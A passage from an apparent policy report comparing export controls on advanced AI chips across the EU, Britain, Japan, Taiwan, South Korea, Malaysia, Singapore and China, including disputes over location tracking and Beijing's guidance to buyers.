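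The EU closed the gap in November 2025, 25 months after BIS did. Under entry 3A501.a.16 in the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025), whether a chip needs a license depends only on its TPP, and entry 4A507 covers computers that contain such chips. Britain moved its controls to the same entry numbers a month later, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025). One reason was that EU controls apply directly in Northern Ireland, so exporters there had followed a different list from exporters in Great Britain.

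The EU copied the American formula for TPP but not the American threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, needs an American license for export to China but falls outside the EU entry. The EU also has no performance density test. A designer could therefore avoid the EU entry by splitting the H100 design into four separately packaged chips, but the American rules for data center chips would still cover them.

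One of the EU's worked examples is also wrong. According to the example, a chip can reach 6,000 with either 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is correct, but the 16-bit figure gives only 4,800 and should be 375 trillion. The drafters probably carried the example over from the American rule. The mistake matters for the A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so exceeds the limit in the example but not the one in the formula. The formula presumably takes precedence, but a cautious exporter would ask for confirmation.

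The older British text had a different ambiguity, because it based a chip's score on the longest input or output of an operation. An A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reading of the British text would have given it a score of 9,984. The EU avoids this ambiguity by counting only the numbers being multiplied.

The figure of 6,000 comes from the 2025 list, which the EU has since updated. The Commission announced the changes on 14 September 2026, and the Council and Parliament then had two months to examine them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The changes took effect on 20 November. AEB's *Check your material master* reports that the update expanded the list of integrated circuits under 3A501, so the old threshold may have changed. Britain scheduled its own update,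 which also covers advanced computing, for 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

European governments can therefore copy each other within weeks. Most of the two-year delay came from finding a legal route around Wassenaar.

An EU member state can publish its own control list without waiting for the EU to act, as Finland did. Other member states can then require licenses for the same items (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Finland's chip entry was still in the July 2026 compilation of national lists. It covers some analog processors, while the EU's 2025 entry covers only digital ones. In November the Finnish government proposed removing overlaps with EU law (Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Export Control News*).

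The European and British entries classify chips by performance, don't require location verification or tamper resistance, and leave the decision on each license to national officials. A European license may not be enough to export an American-designed chip. The January 2026 American rule allows case-by-case review of H200 exports from the United States, but BIS still applies a presumption of denial to re-exports from other countries (Baker McKenzie, 2026). If a Dutch company wanted to resell its H200s to China, BIS would probably refuse even if the Dutch government approved the sale.

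A government can adopt the same measure as the United States without accepting American leadership. In late November the EU told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Japan changed its rules in several steps, which *Japan Export Trade Control Order Amendments (October 2026)* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes for exporters. According to Hamamoto, in May 2025 Japan added chips with high memory bandwidth to its control list, along with chipmaking equipment and design software, and required a license for every destination. Memory bandwidth is the H20's main strength, and a TPP threshold of 6,000 does not cover that chip.

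In October 2025 Japan also tightened its catch-all controls, which apply to goods below the listed thresholds. Exporters of certain integrated circuits must now check the end user even for ordinary destinations, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese compliance company. The changes followed American concern about re-exports of Nvidia GPUs to China, but Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions* found no explicit plan to ban such re-exports. Japan relies on exporters to know their customers, and the amendments don't require chips to report their location.

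In February 2026 Japan began to control equipment containing FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after purchase. The EU and Britain had added similar entries to their control lists in the previous three months. When these governments have agreed on a control in advance, they can adopt it at nearly the same time.

Taiwan can't join the Wassenaar Arrangement because most members don't recognize it as a state. It models its dual-use list on the EU's, but a new EU threshold applies in Taiwan only once Taiwan's trade agency adopts the updated list. In June 2025, Taiwan also added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of buyers that exporters need special permission to supply. This restriction applies regardless of a chip's specifications, so redesigning a chip can't avoid it, but buying through a new shell company might.

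South Korea's export control list follows the multilateral groups, so a blocked proposal at Wassenaar leaves a larger gap in its controls unless the government acts by itself. The country's biggest role is in memory, with SK Hynix and Samsung making most of the world's HBM. The American control of December 2024 applies to their HBM exports because both companies use American technology. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea is known to require location verification on exported AI chips.

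### Malaysia's permits

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. AFP's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) quotes the trade ministry as saying the measure would "close regulatory gaps" while Malaysia considered adding the chips to its strategic items list. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, according to Bernama, the national news agency. Importing chips for use in a Malaysian data center doesn't require the permit.

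An applicant must also provide a re-export license from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. Malaysia therefore keeps up with American thresholds better than the EU does, because it has no threshold of its own to update and an application fails if BIS refuses the re-export license.

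The permit requirement gives Malaysian officers a reason to stop undeclared GPUs, which addresses one weakness in American enforcement. It is less effective against smugglers who relabel servers and never apply for a permit. The requirement also rests on a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and Baker McKenzie thought it was unclear whether Malaysia would enforce it against sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

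A year later, in July 2026, Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the licensing requirement, citing the security exception in trade law. The notification, WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still describes AI chips as "unlisted strategic goods", which suggests the arrangement was still provisional.

### Singapore's prosecutions

Singapore has relied on fraud law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use their servers. K. Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, said the servers probably contained Nvidia chips, were worth about $390 million and had gone on to Malaysia. Ministers have also said that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it won't let companies use deception to evade those controls through Singapore.

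A fraud charge has no performance threshold, so it applies equally to an H100, an H20 or any future chip. But prosecutors have to prove that someone lied. A reseller who told the supplier the truth, or whose supplier never asked, would be much harder to convict. Prosecutors also bring fraud cases after the chips have left, so these cases punish diversion but don't show where the chips are.

Billing records are a poor guide to the scale of gray-market trade in chips. Singapore accounted for about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, but the government said that physical deliveries there made up less than 1 percent. Many companies pay through Singapore offices for chips that go elsewhere, so customs inspectors in Singapore may never see most of the chips billed there. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes both Singapore and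 Malaysia as alleged gray markets for China.

### Data laws and location reports

Privacy law is unlikely to prevent location checks in Singapore or Malaysia. Each country has a Personal Data Protection Act, which protects information about identifiable people, but a signed ping reply identifies only a GPU. A registry could contain personal data if it listed employees or individual owners, but both laws allow companies to send such data abroad under certain conditions.

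Contracts may cause more trouble than privacy law. A data center might have promised a bank or a government agency not to reveal where its computers are. A landmark server in Singapore could reduce the problem by timing chips' responses locally and sending BIS only a pass or fail result for each chip.

China's Data Security Law is a bigger obstacle. It forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese company with licensed H200s might therefore need the Chinese government's permission to answer questions from BIS. This would affect audits and inventories as well as pings.

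### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip and provide documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

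Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial in which he also opposed adding kill switches.

The regulator had based its accusation about an existing chip on a proposal for future chips. The Chip Security Act had not passed, and Nvidia's later location software was limited to Blackwell-class chips, according to Tang and Tran. The H20, an older Hopper chip, has a built-in key that could support a location check, but that is very different from a hidden off-switch. The timing also suggests a commercial or diplomatic motive, since Washington had agreed to resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier.

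An earlier case gave reason to treat the summons as a threat to sales. In 2023 the same regulator reviewed products from Micron, an American memory maker, and then told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

### China's guidance to buyers

The Chinese government later discouraged purchases of American chips on broader grounds. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D. Both this instruction and buyers' hopes for something better could explain the card's weak sales. In November, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.

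Beijing continued to press companies to buy domestic chips after Washington approved H200 sales. Tang and Tran cite reports that it was making some import approvals conditional on such purchases, under a "70:30" ratio, and warning companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They think Beijing is trying to use American chips to relieve shortages while Chinese production grows.

China sets security requirements for some domestic processors. Since 2023 a state testing center has published lists of CPUs and operating systems it considers secure and reliable, and government buyers use these lists. The early ones included no Intel or AMD processors. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to a list of approved government suppliers. These lists mainly show which suppliers Beijing trusts.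 They aren't known to require location verification, which the government has little need for because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips at home.

### Whether tracking drives buyers to Chinese chips

Nvidia argues that foreign customers will choose Chinese chips if American ones come with tracking. Tang and Tran find the mechanism plausible, because each new monitoring condition gives foreign governments a counterintelligence reason to prefer "sovereign compute", meaning computing power they control.

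The 2026 sales evidence shows little switching of this kind. Chinese companies have the strongest reason to distrust American chips, yet they have ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500 cards. Nvidia may fill only a small share of those orders, but the orders are good evidence of what the buyers want. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong also had buyers, but Beijing was holding the chips back.

The two products differ in a way that partly supports Nvidia's argument. H200 buyers must accept screening of remote users and other conditions, while Chinese companies can buy the RTX PRO 5500 without them under the current rules. Buyers may well prefer an American chip with fewer conditions, but that is different from preferring a Chinese chip. Beijing's import decisions and the RTX PRO 5500's lower price also complicate the comparison.

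Supply also limits how many customers could switch to Chinese chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that implies Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 comparable chips in 2026, and Chinese companies would want most of those. A cloud company in Malaysia that disliked tracking might struggle to find enough Huawei chips to replace its Nvidia ones. This limit will matter less if Chinese production grows quickly.

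Chatham House says countries also want their own systems because Washington changes its policy too often for allies to plan around it. It warns those allies against depending on technology they don't control. A buyer who avoids Nvidia for that reason might have done so even if Nvidia's chips had no location check. A government can also have sovereign compute without Chinese chips, since it can own a data center full of Nvidia GPUs.

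The proposals still gave Beijing a public justification for the H20 summons. But its later restrictions also covered products with no known tracking function, which fits a policy of building up Chinese chipmakers better than a fear of surveillance.

Customers outside China would provide a fairer test of Nvidia's warning, because they can usually choose chips without Beijing's approval. Nvidia's tracking requirement for overseas neoclouds dates only from 30 November 2026. If those neoclouds start buying Chinese chips while similar customers without the requirement stay with Nvidia, the warning will look much stronger.
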